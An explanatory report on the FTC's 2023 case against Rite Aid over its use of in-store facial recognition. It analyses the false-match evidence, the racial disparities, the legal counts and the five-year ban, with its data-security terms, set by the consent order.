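# The FTC's 2023 Five-Year Ban on Rite Aid's Use of Facial Recognition

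## What was Rite Aid doing in its stores, and how did the public find out?

From October 2012 to July 2020, the American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition cameras in about 200 of its stores to look for people it had listed as suspected shoplifters or troublemakers. On December 19, 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, sued the company in federal court in Pennsylvania. The FTC alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that employees acting on them had followed, searched, accused and expelled innocent customers. It also accused Rite Aid of violating an earlier settlement, the 2010 order, which required the company to protect personal data. Rite Aid, by then in bankruptcy, had agreed to a settlement, which the FTC announced the same day. The terms included a five-year ban on using facial recognition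 for surveillance. Fortune (2023) noted that the company neither confirmed nor denied the allegations.

### The agency and the technology

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and can send its own lawyers to federal court to do so. This general law mattered because the United States had few rules specific to facial recognition. *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (Dastin, 2020), the Reuters investigation that exposed the program, described the technology as largely unregulated. Several states, including Illinois and Texas, required disclosure or consent or limited government use, and some cities barred their own officials from using it.

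Rite Aid's facial recognition system performed identification, or one-to-many matching, in which software compares one face with a collection of stored images and looks for any that match. Most people know facial recognition from unlocking a phone, which uses verification, or one-to-one matching. The phone compares the face in front of it only with the owner's.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, explains how face recognition works in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Developers train a neural network on many photographs until it gives a high similarity score to two pictures of the same person and a low score to pictures of different people. The software reports a match when the score is above a chosen cutoff. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false positives, which in a store are alerts that wrongly identify a customer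 as someone on the list, but it also misses more of the people who are on it.

The setting also matters, because a shopper walks past a ceiling camera without posing, perhaps without knowing it is there, and a mistaken match can bring a security guard over. Someone unlocking their own phone faces the camera, wants the match to succeed, and can type a passcode if it fails.

### From enrollment to alert

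The FTC's (2023) complaint gives the fullest account of the system. No court tested that account, because the case ended in a consent order, a binding settlement without a ruling on the charges. But much of the account draws on Rite Aid's own records and training materials, and it broadly agrees with what store security agents had told Reuters three years earlier.

Two successive vendors supplied the technology and operated it at Rite Aid's direction. Most of the equipped stores were in and around large cities, including New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Detroit and Seattle. The vendors or Rite Aid built a watchlist, a database of people the company considered "persons of interest." Rite Aid listed people because it believed they had committed or attempted a crime in one of its stores, or because police had circulated a "Be On the Look Out" notice. Each person's entry, called an enrollment,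 held an image and, if known, a name, a year of birth and a note of the alleged behavior.

Many of the watchlist images were stills from closed-circuit television, pictures saved from the facial recognition cameras, or mobile phone snapshots. Some employees enrolled photographs of driver's licenses and other identity cards, or of pictures on a video monitor. According to the FTC, Rite Aid trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible." The watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept their images indefinitely.

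Agents who spoke to Dastin described a more careful routine under the second vendor. The cameras photographed and filmed everyone who entered and built a profile of each face. After witnessing a crime (or, by one agent's account, just suspicious behavior), agents found the person's profile on a smartphone and added it to the watchlist with a manager's approval. Two agents said they lost access to other shoppers' images after ten days. Rite Aid described "multiple layers of meaningful human review." Both accounts can be true, since a manager may approve every entry while the company presses for more of them.

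Cameras then captured, or tried to capture, the face of every customer who entered or moved through the store, and the software compared each face with the enrollment images. It gave each comparison a confidence score, a number estimating how likely the two images were to show the same person. When a score exceeded a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, the software sent a match alert to store employees' company-issued phones.

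An alert generally showed the stored image, the live image and an instruction, but not the match's score. Employees therefore had to judge by eye and could not tell a strong match from one that had barely cleared the threshold. The score would still have been an imperfect guide, since, according to FAS, such numbers may not correspond to the true probability that a match is right.

Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction attached to a match if they believed the match was correct. The instruction depended on why the company had enrolled the person. "Observe and Provide Customer Service" was the mildest, and "Pharmacy Patient – Escort to Pharmacy" evidently allowed for people with prescriptions to collect. For a "911 Alert," staff were to call the police and report that a potentially violent or dangerous person had entered. Most enrollments carried the instruction "Approach and Identify,"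 which meant approaching the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused. If the match was a false positive, employees following this instruction would ask the wrong person to leave.

### Why a long watchlist multiplies false alarms

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the length of the list does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software, gives the formula in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Let FMR be the false match rate, the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in one comparison, and let N be the number of enrollments. A visitor who is not on the watchlist avoids a false alert only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold. The chance of a false alert is therefore:

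1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the chance of falsely matching an innocent visitor is small, it is roughly the number of watchlist enrollments times the false match rate (N × FMR). With 20,000 enrollments and a false match rate of one in a million, for example, the chance is about 2% for each innocent visitor. A store with 500 such visitors a day would get about ten false alerts daily. With only 200 enrollments, the same software would produce about one every ten days.

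The proportion of alerts that are wrong also depends on how often listed people come in. If one of them visits the store that day and the software recognizes them, employees receive about eleven alerts, ten of which identify the wrong person. Most alerts can therefore be wrong even if the software makes a mistake in only one of every million comparisons.

The real figure could be much higher or lower. One in a million is a false match rate at which NIST sets the cutoff when it tests software on pairs of mugshots. FAS warns that identification from poor images may produce errors many orders of magnitude more often than verification under tightly controlled conditions. But NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not search by making N separate comparisons, and some keep the rate of false positives steady as the list grows. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never tested its system's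 accuracy, so the company had no false match rate of its own to put into the formula. Its policy was to enroll people widely, and an enrollment in one city could trigger alerts in stores across the country.

### The Reuters investigation

In March 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union published a blog post criticizing retailers, including Rite Aid, for their suspected use of facial recognition. Reuters confirmed Rite Aid's use of it in an investigation published on July 28, 2020. The investigation drew on thousands of pages of internal documents from Rite Aid and its suppliers, and on interviews with more than 40 people familiar with the systems. Most of the current and former employees among them spoke anonymously.

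Reuters journalists also visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020 and found facial recognition cameras in 33 of them. The cameras, which the journalists identified by their labels, hung on poles from the ceiling near entrances and in cosmetics aisles. To compare neighborhoods, the journalists used government survey data to estimate who lived in the census areas within a quarter of a mile of each Manhattan store and three-quarters of a mile of each Los Angeles store (Reuters, 2020).

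| Stores compared | Number | With facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer areas, both cities | 25 | 17 |
| Wealthier areas, both cities | 40 | 10 |
| Areas of unclear wealth, both cities | 10 | 6 |
| Manhattan stores rated "MedHigh" for risk of loss, white areas | 10 | 2 |
| Manhattan stores rated "MedHigh" for risk of loss, non-white areas | 10 | 8 |

Stores in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have the cameras as stores in wealthier ones. Stores were more than three times as likely to have them in areas where people of color made up the largest racial or ethnic group. Rite Aid replied that the rollout was "data-driven," based on each store's theft history and infrastructure and on local and national crime data.

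If theft was more common in poorer areas, that could explain the first comparison, but it explains the Manhattan figures less well. In a 2016 spreadsheet, Rite Aid's asset protection unit had given 20 higher-earning stores the same rating for risk of loss, yet the cameras were four times as common in the non-white areas. The sample is small and the ratings were about four years old when the journalists visited, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The FTC's national figures show a similar pattern. White people were the largest group in the areas around about 80% of all Rite Aid stores, but around only about 40% of the stores with facial recognition. The agency says Rite Aid gave priority to what the company called "urban" areas and to stores along public transportation routes, which could have produced this pattern without any racial aim.

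Dastin named the vendors, which the FTC's complaint leaves anonymous. The first was FaceFirst, whose technology Rite Aid piloted in Los Angeles around 2012. All ten current and former security agents who told Reuters about the system said it regularly misidentified people. Another source said that when photos were blurry or taken at an odd angle, the system would "generate 500 hits in an hour all across the United States."

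FaceFirst's chief executive, Peter Trepp, said that Reuters' findings about the company contained "extensive factual inaccuracies." He would not discuss possible clients, but said that FaceFirst ran more than 12 trillion comparisons a day without any known complaints. The lack of known complaints is weak evidence of accuracy. At that volume, one false match per million comparisons would yield 12 million false matches a day.

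Tristan Jackson-Stankunas may have experienced such a mistake. He was looking for air freshener in a Los Angeles Rite Aid in September 2016 when a manager ordered him to leave, citing a security image of a suspected thief from another store in 2013. Jackson-Stankunas, who is Black, said he had nothing in common with the man in the picture except race. The store had FaceFirst equipment by then, but Reuters could not confirm that the software had prompted the manager.

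In early 2018, Rite Aid began replacing FaceFirst with a system from DeepCam, a small Colorado company. Six agents who had used both systems found DeepCam more accurate, but three said it also picked up faces from bus advertisements and T-shirts, and one had seen it capture Marilyn Monroe's face.

One of DeepCam's two founders, Jingfeng Liu, also chaired a facial recognition firm in Shenzhen whose largest outside investor was a Chinese government fund. Internal records indicated that the Shenzhen firm had helped develop DeepCam's product. Marco Rubio, then acting chair of the Senate intelligence committee, called the potential link to China "outrageous." Reuters found no evidence that Rite Aid's data had gone to China, and both founders denied that the companies had shared any data. The FTC's later case did not depend on the connection.

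### Rite Aid's replies and the shutdown

Rite Aid confirmed the program to Reuters. The company said the technology had nothing to do with race and was meant to deter theft and protect staff and customers from violence. Cathy Langley, its vice president of asset protection, said the technology, which she called "feature matching," had reduced violence and organized crime in the stores. Bob Oberosler, who previously held that post and had decided to deploy an early version, argued that approaching known offenders before they stole again was safer for employees. These benefits are plausible, but neither executive gave figures that an outsider could check.

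Accounts conflict on whether Rite Aid told customers about its use of facial recognition. Rite Aid told Reuters in February 2020 that it had informed customers through signs in its stores and a written policy posted on its website that year. Reporters found no notice in more than a third of the stores they visited that had the technology. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not inform consumers at all and had instructed employees not to reveal the technology to customers or the media. If reporters saw signs in the remaining stores, the FTC's allegation is too broad for the program's last months, but it may be accurate for earlier years, since the store visits began only in October 2019.

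Rite Aid ended the program in July 2020. The company told Reuters it had quit using the software after Reuters sent it the findings of its investigation, about a week before publication. It later said all the cameras were off. Rite Aid attributed the decision partly to "a larger industry conversation," in which other large technology companies were rethinking facial recognition. It also said a new leadership team was reviewing practices across the company. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent.

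In its statement on the 2023 settlement, Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the program as a pilot in "a limited number of stores" and said it had ended the program before the FTC's investigation began. The program did cover only about 200 of some 2,400 stores, but "pilot" describes it poorly. It ran for almost eight years, and the head of a retail industry research group told Reuters that it was one of the largest in the business, if not the largest. Even if Rite Aid stopped before the FTC began to investigate, it could still have stopped because of Reuters. In requesting a court order against future violations, the FTC argued that a company that had quit only under the threat of publicity, and still ran pharmacies, had both the means and the incentive to start again.

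## What did the FTC say was unlawful, and how strong was its evidence?

The FTC's complaint contained two counts, both under Section 5. In Count I, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had engaged in an unfair practice by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to address the harm that false positives were likely to cause. The FTC did not argue that facial recognition is unlawful in itself. Count II concerned the personal data that Rite Aid shared with other companies.

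### The unfairness test

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC did not need to show how many customers Rite Aid had harmed.

The FTC said Rite Aid employees had harmed customers by following them, searching them, accusing them of theft in front of their children or employers, calling the police, and turning them away before they could buy medicine. The agency had said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the searches, police calls and lost purchases gave the unfairness count a firmer basis than humiliation alone would have.

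Customers could hardly have avoided these injuries, because even those who knew about the cameras could not have known that they themselves resembled someone on the watchlist.

The FTC said least about benefits, asserting in one sentence that they did not outweigh the harm. It did not discuss Rite Aid's claims about theft and violence. This gap matters less than it might seem, because the alleged offense was running the system without safeguards. The relevant benefits are therefore those of leaving out the safeguards, rather than those of catching shoplifters. Leaving them out saved Rite Aid some money and effort, but it is hard to see how it benefited customers.

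The FTC had announced this approach seven months earlier, on May 18, 2023, in a unanimously approved policy statement on biometric information. *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority*, from the law firm Wiley, called the steps the FTC expected of companies "relatively prescriptive." They included checking that staff operate the technology as intended and that its use is unlikely to harm consumers, according to Mondaq's *FTC to Scrutinize Commercial Use of Biometric Information Moving Forward*. *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork*, from the law firm Steptoe, explained that such statements lack the force of law but set out how the agency interprets Section 5. This one came almost three years after Rite Aid switched off its system, so it could not have guided the company. The FTC had to show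 that Rite Aid could have foreseen the harm at the time.

### Five alleged failures

The FTC listed five ways in which Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions. One was that it never considered how a false positive could harm a customer. After the initial pilot, an internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed a single risk: "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance." Yet the company had told employees to call the police in response to some alerts, so it could have foreseen that a mistaken alert might lead the police to confront an innocent person.

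Rite Aid also failed to test the software's accuracy, and asked neither vendor for test results. In its contract, the first vendor made no promises about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for "any false identification or misidentification." Rite Aid therefore could not claim to have relied on the vendor's assurances, though the disclaimer is not evidence that the product was bad, since software sellers often disclaim liability. The second vendor labeled each match "PROBABLE" in its alerts and advised discretion. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores before expanding, but did not measure false positives during the pilot.

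Rite Aid's rules required enrollment images to have even lighting, a neutral expression and a view of both ears, but employees regularly broke them. One employee told a vendor that most images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. An executive reported that an enrollment uploaded earlier the same day, with an instruction to contact the police, had already caused "dozens of false alerts."

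Research supports the FTC's claim that poor images cause false positives. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) explains that significant blur or very low resolution in the image being searched can raise the false-positive rate. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face recognition tests, gave an example of a tiny, low-resolution image that produced a high score against a picture of someone else.

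The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid failed to train employees properly. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that employees had received it. The materials covered how to use the app and enter new people but included little or nothing about false positives, and Rite Aid never taught anyone how to compare two faces. This undermines the company's claim that human review protected customers. Grother considers software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are untrained, tired or in a hurry.

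Employees also went further than their instructions. After alerts with instructions to observe a customer or provide service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Rite Aid told employees to call out the enrolled person's name before asking anyone to leave, which might have caught some mistakes. But by July 2020 most enrollments had no name, and employees had recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of a nameless enrollment.

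Finally, Rite Aid did not monitor the results. The first vendor's system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second vendor's system did, and Rite Aid required employees to "resolve" every alert by entering the outcome, with "Bad Match" as one option. From December 2019 to July 2020, employees left about two thirds of alerts unresolved.

### Many errors, but no error rate

Most of the FTC's figures cover those same eight months, the last of the program. Employees marked thousands of alerts as false positives. More than 5,000 alerts occurred over 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 were so far from another alert for the same enrollment, and so close to it in time, that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

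These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. Some are also stronger evidence of error than others. An alert 100 miles away may be correct, because thieves travel, but when two alerts place one person in Los Angeles and Philadelphia at nearly the same time, at least one must be wrong.

The clearest evidence comes from individual enrollments:

| Place of enrollment | Period | Alerts | Where they occurred | Recorded outcomes |
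|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Five days | Over 900 | More than 130 stores across the country | Some customers asked to leave |
| The Bronx, New York | May 16 to July 2020 | Over 1,000 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | Under 3% recorded, all "Bad Matches" |
| Near Seattle | December 2019 to July 2020 | Hundreds | Over half near New York City, under 10% near Seattle | Most not recorded; over three quarters of the rest "Bad Matches" |
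| Norfolk, Virginia | December 2019 to July 2020 | Hundreds | Mostly near Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia | Most not recorded; over 100 "Bad Matches" |

The Bronx enrollment generated about a thousand alerts. For them to be correct, the person would have had to cross the country and then set off cameras around Los Angeles more than a dozen times a day for about ten weeks. On at least four occasions, they would also have had to appear in both New York and California within 24 hours. Employees recorded outcomes for only about 30 of the alerts, and every one was a "Bad Match." Almost all of the alerts must have been false, though they did not necessarily involve a thousand different customers, since one shopper could trigger several.

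This one image produced roughly a fifth of the 5,000 long-distance alerts. A weekly list of the enrollments with the most alerts would have revealed the image, and deleting it would have prevented hundreds of mistakes. This is stronger evidence for the charge that Rite Aid failed to monitor its system than an overall error rate would be.

The records are not enough to calculate such a rate. Calculating an innocent customer's chance of triggering an alert requires the number of people the cameras scanned, which the FTC does not give. Calculating the share of alerts that were wrong requires the outcomes of all alerts or of a representative sample. Suppose that employees resolved 100 of 300 alerts and marked 50 of those as wrong. The share of all alerts that were wrong could then be anywhere from 17%, if the other 200 were all correct, to 83%, if they were all wrong. Even this range assumes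 that untrained employees judged the first 100 correctly.

The Bronx alerts were nearly 5% of all alerts in their period, which implies that the system issued more than 20,000 alerts in about ten weeks. At that pace, it would have issued over 60,000 in eight months, and about one in twelve would have been long-distance alerts. This estimate is rough because the pandemic makes that spring's pace an unreliable guide. Still, the long-distance alerts were probably a small minority, and the records do not show how many of the others were wrong.

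### The evidence of bias

The FTC claimed that Rite Aid used facial recognition disproportionately in non-White areas and that the technology worked less well for some groups. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

In a chain of about 2,400 stores, 200 of them equipped, the FTC's shares for plurality-White areas, where White people are the largest group (80% of all stores, 40% of equipped ones), work out as follows:

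- Plurality non-White areas: 120 of 480 stores, or 25%
- Plurality-White areas: 80 of 1,920 stores, or about 4%

A store in a plurality non-White area was therefore about six times as likely to have the technology as a store elsewhere. Even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone, people who shopped in these areas would have faced more of its mistakes.

The FTC based its claim about accuracy on confidence scores and had no measured error rates by race or sex. Alerts in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores than those in plurality-White areas. Alerts for enrollments with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores than those for enrollments with typically masculine names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, so the FTC inferred that women and people of color faced more false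 positives.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. Neighborhoods are a rough proxy for the race of individual customers. The comparison by sex leaves out much of the watchlist because most enrollments had no name by July 2020. Worse lighting or cameras in some stores could also have lowered the scores of correct matches. The FTC said Latino customers were among those especially likely to suffer false positives, but it reported no score comparison for plurality-Latino areas. Its specific evidence about Latino customers was that they were more likely to encounter the technology.

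Scores can also hide bias. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false-positive rates differ when an algorithm's scores are shifted for one group relative to another. If the software gives photos of two different Black women an unusually high score, the false alert will look like a confident match. Evidence based on low scores could therefore understate the problem as well as overstate it.

Independent tests make the FTC's claim plausible. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes leading algorithms as very accurate but reports that false positives are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. The size of the gap varies enormously by algorithm. One had a false-positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, while for another the difference was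 within a factor of three. These differences appeared even with good photographs.

Part of such a gap can come from who is on the list. NIST's test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more chances to produce a mistake. NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men enrolled, in which false matches occur only between people of the same sex:

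- Women: 20,000 enrollments × 1 false match per 100,000 comparisons = 0.2, or about 20% of searches
- Men: 80,000 enrollments × 1 false match per 10 million comparisons = 0.008, or 0.8% of searches

Women are a minority of this database but have about 25 times as many false positives per search. Only a test of Rite Aid's software with the company's own watchlist and customers could show whether something similar happened there.

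In its press release, the FTC dropped the qualification and stated as fact that the technology was more likely to generate false positives in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian communities. The FTC had inferred this difference from the scores, not measured it. FAS later repeated that regulators had noted "higher false-positive rates" in those communities.

### Harm to customers and Rite Aid's denial

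Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another case, the system matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair." Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realized the mistake. Rite Aid investigated the incident internally but, according to the FTC, did not change its policies.

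Several customers told Rite Aid they believed they had been racially profiled. One wrote that "[e]very black man is not [a] thief" and that the experience had changed how it felt to walk into a store. The FTC did not say how many innocent customers employees confronted. There could be far fewer confrontations than false alerts, since employees sometimes recognized a bad match and did nothing.

Rite Aid rejected the facial recognition allegations, but its public statement did not dispute any particular incident or figure. The complaint supports the company's word "limited," because 130 stores were a majority of those with the technology, which puts the total below 260. The company's word "pilot" does not fit the FTC's account, which describes a pilot in a small number of stores followed by an expansion.

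Rite Aid's point that it had stopped using facial recognition before the investigation might have helped it in court. The FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. In 2019, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania upheld the dismissal of an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, whose alleged misconduct had ended years earlier. Rite Aid's system had been off for more than three years, so the FTC would have had to persuade a judge that the company was likely to start again.

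### The 2010 order and Count II

Count II did not have this weakness, because the FTC alleged that Rite Aid was still violating the 2010 order. That order arose from how Rite Aid threw away personal records. From 2006 to 2008, television stations and other news outlets found pharmacy labels and job applications with legible personal details in open dumpsters behind Rite Aid stores in at least seven cities. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had misled customers by promising to protect their information, and that its careless disposal was unfair. Rite Aid settled without admitting a violation.

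The 2010 order required Rite Aid to have a comprehensive information security program, fully documented in writing. The company had to choose service providers capable of protecting personal information and require them by contract to do so. An independent professional had to assess the program every two years. Rite Aid also had to keep documents about its compliance for five years, including any that cast doubt on it.

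From 2017, Rite Aid gave personal information to more than 420 service providers. Its policies required vendors to answer security questions in writing, but it often assessed them in phone calls and meetings instead. Employees had a form with eight standard questions for recording the answers, but on many occasions they left most of it blank. Rite Aid had no supporting documents for some vendors it considered "high risk." Many contracts contained few or no security requirements.

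By January 2020, Rite Aid's independent assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had warned the company that it was not consistently reassessing its vendors. Two years later, another independent assessor, Protiviti, reported the same problem, along with missing risk assessments and inadequate contracts. When the FTC demanded the records in December 2022, Rite Aid failed to produce hundreds of contracts or security assessments.

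The missing records are strong evidence of a violation, because the order required written documentation whether or not the vendors were secure. The evidence of injury is much weaker. The FTC asserted that the failures were likely to harm consumers, but identified nobody whose data had leaked. It mentioned that a large pharmaceutical company, which Rite Aid had not properly assessed, had a data breach in 2021, but did not say that the breach exposed Rite Aid customers.

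The weakness matters because of how the FTC framed the count. The FTC Act lets the government seek civil penalties from a company that violates a Commission order, without proving consumer injury. In Count II, the FTC instead pleaded the violation itself as an unfair practice and sought an injunction, so it had to meet all three parts of the unfairness test, including substantial injury.

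## What does the order forbid and require, and how did it take effect during a bankruptcy?

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 5, 2024 bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The ban is a single sentence in a 29-page order that lasts at least 20 years. Most of the remaining pages deal with data security or set conditions for other biometric surveillance, and those conditions also apply to facial recognition once the ban ends.

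### The ban

For five years, Rite Aid may not deploy or use a "Facial Recognition or Analysis System," or help anyone else do so, in any retail store, retail pharmacy or online retail platform. The ban covers any business that Rite Aid controls and applies whether the company acts directly or through an intermediary, such as a security contractor. The five years began when the FTC published the order on its website, so the ban ends around March 2029.

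The order's definitions make the ban broader than the program that prompted it. They cover any system used at least partly for security or surveillance that analyzes faces to generate an "output" about consumers, which can be a prediction or inference as well as a match. Rite Aid could not replace its watchlist with software that guesses from a shopper's expression whether they are about to steal, even though such software identifies nobody. Adding human review would not exempt a system, because the definition applies "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being."

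Security purposes include controlling access to places, goods and information, so the ban also seems to cover some identity verification, such as a face scan Rite Aid might use to log customers into their online accounts. The ban doesn't cover facial analysis used only for marketing, unless it amounts to surveillance, which includes tracking people's location or behavior without their consent.

The order makes three exceptions:

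- Ordinary cameras, if nobody uses their footage to generate outputs
- Systems that identify employees, contractors or agents for their work, with their consent
- Systems that licensed health professionals use exclusively to provide medical services, with the patient's consent

Consent must follow a clear disclosure that is separate from any privacy policy, and Rite Aid may not infer it from someone closing a notice. The ban does not cover warehouses because they are not retail premises. The FTC mentioned in its complaint that one of the vendors had also contracted to supply biometric technology for Rite Aid's distribution centers.

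### Deleting the images and what came from them

Rite Aid had 45 days to delete all photos and videos of consumers that it had used or collected in running facial recognition, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from them. The requirement covered ordinary shoppers as well as people on the watchlist. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

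Deleting only the photos would have achieved little, because face recognition software converts each photo into a set of numbers and compares those. A company that kept the numbers could go on matching people. A vendor could also train its software on customers' images and keep the improved model after deleting them. The FTC did not allege that either vendor had done this, and in this case the requirement to delete "data" probably mattered more than the requirement to delete "models" or "algorithms."

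Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every outside party that had received the material, send each one the complaint and the order, instruct it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt, so police departments could keep any images they had received. The deletion duty binds outsiders only if they know of the order and are acting in concert with Rite Aid, so a former vendor could argue that it isn't bound.

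### The conditions for biometric surveillance

Rite Aid could use other kinds of biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, as soon as it met the order's conditions. After the five-year ban ended, the same conditions would apply to facial recognition until the order expired, at least 15 years later.

Rite Aid must assess a system's risks in writing before switching it on, and again at least once a year. The assessment must cover what could happen to a customer after a mistake, how the developers trained the software, and the racial makeup of the areas around the chosen stores. It must also cover whether customers can avoid the system without losing access to the store. Rite Aid's contracts must require vendors to supply the information it needs for the assessment.

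Rite Aid must also test a system before using it and every year after that, on people who have expressly consented. The tests must closely replicate real conditions, including the role of employees. They must measure how often outputs are wrong, using independent evidence such as identity documents, and check for statistically significant differences by race, sex, age and disability.

The order sets no minimum number of volunteers, and a small test could easily miss such differences. If the system wrongly flagged 2% of one group and 4% of another, a test with 100 volunteers from each would typically produce two false alerts in the first group and four in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Rite Aid would need roughly 1,100 volunteers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

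Employees who operate the system must receive training at least once a year. The training must cover how to judge whether a match is correct and human weaknesses such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For each output, Rite Aid must record whether it judged the output inaccurate and what employees did in response.

The company must have a reasonable basis for each enrollment and enforce written standards for image quality. At least once a month, it must review the watchlist and remove any image that has produced two or more inaccurate outputs. It must also remove images that fall below the quality standards or are older than the retention limit, which is normally five years at most.

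Rite Aid must post notices about the system in its stores and online. It must tell each person it enrolls, in writing, why they were enrolled and how to get a copy of the image. It must also write to anyone it acts against in a way that could harm them. It must acknowledge complaints within seven days and answer them within another 30 days.

Rite Aid may skip the individual notices when safety concerns or the nature of a security incident make them impossible. This exception could remove much of the notice requirement, since most enrollments on an anti-theft watchlist stem from a security incident. Most of Rite Aid's enrollments had no name, and the order does not specify whether the company may enroll people it cannot contact.

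Finally, Rite Aid must not start or continue using a system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate. The same applies if it has reason to believe that mistakes could seriously harm customers and it cannot substantially eliminate the risk in good time.

The accuracy requirement could be demanding. In the earlier invented example of a store with 20,000 enrollments, ten of eleven alerts were wrong. If "likely to be accurate" means more likely right than wrong, that store would have to shorten its watchlist, tighten its threshold or switch the system off.

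### The Bronx enrollment under these rules

The Bronx image that set off over 1,000 alerts, nearly all around Los Angeles, shows where the rules would have helped.

| Stage | Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment on May 16, 2020 | Reasonable basis and image standards | Keeps the image out if it is poor (the FTC did not describe its quality) |
| First alerts in Los Angeles | Trained staff; a record of every output | Two bad matches on file within days |
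| Staff act against a customer | Written notice and a way to complain | A complaint leads to an investigation, which can add to the count of errors |
| First monthly review, by mid-June | Removal after two inaccurate outputs | Rite Aid must delete the image |

The monthly review is the most dependable of these safeguards. Although most outcomes went unrecorded, employees had marked about 30 of the alerts as "Bad Matches," far more than the two needed for removal. But at a steady pace of about 14 alerts a day, the image could have produced around 400 before a monthly review. To prevent most of those, Rite Aid would have had to check its records more often than the order requires.

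### Data security

The order also gave Rite Aid 90 days to set up a new information security program. The company must assess every vendor's security in writing, obtain supporting documents before sharing personal data, and keep the records for five years. These terms address the failures alleged in Count II. An FTC-approved outside assessor must examine the program after its first 180 days and then every two years, and may not rely mainly on management's word. A senior executive must certify compliance with the whole order every year.

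The 90 days ended in early June 2024. On about June 6, Rite Aid discovered that someone had impersonated an employee, compromised the employee's login credentials and entered its business systems, according to the *Bianucci et al v Rite Aid Corporation Preliminary Approval Order*. The FTC's order required phishing-resistant login checks, which are meant to prevent this kind of intrusion. The breach does not prove that Rite Aid had missed the deadline, since good safeguards can fail. Rite Aid settled the resulting customer lawsuit for $6.8 million, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $6.8 Million Settlement Of Rite Aid Data Breach Class Action* (2025).

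### How the order took effect

Rite Aid filed for Chapter 11 on October 15, 2023, two months before the FTC sued. A bankruptcy filing normally triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the company so that creditors cannot race each other for its assets. The FTC relied on an exception in the Bankruptcy Code, 11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4), for government actions that enforce "police or regulatory power." The exception lets an agency enforce laws that protect the public, but not collect a money judgment.

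The exception allowed the FTC to sue, but a company in Chapter 11 generally needs the bankruptcy court's permission to settle. The FTC therefore announced that the order would take effect only after that court and the federal district court approved it and the 2010 order was then changed.

The FTC's *Decision* describes the last two steps but gives no date for the bankruptcy court's approval. On February 26, 2024, Judge Kelley B. Hodge of the federal district court in Pennsylvania entered the settlement. Rite Aid agreed in the settlement that the Commission could reopen the 2010 case and gave up its right to contest the change. The Commission replaced the 2010 order on March 5.

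This last step strengthened the ban. A first unfair practice generally carries no civil penalty, but Rite Aid could have faced one for violating a Commission order if it had resumed using facial recognition during the ban.

### Why Rite Aid paid no fine

The complaint asked for an injunction and made no specific request for money. Legal limits largely explain this for the facial recognition count. The FTC sued under Section 13(b), which it had used for decades to recover money for consumers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorize such awards. The FTC can still seek compensation through a slower process, but in a case like this it would have to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which would be hard when the company is accused mainly of carelessness.

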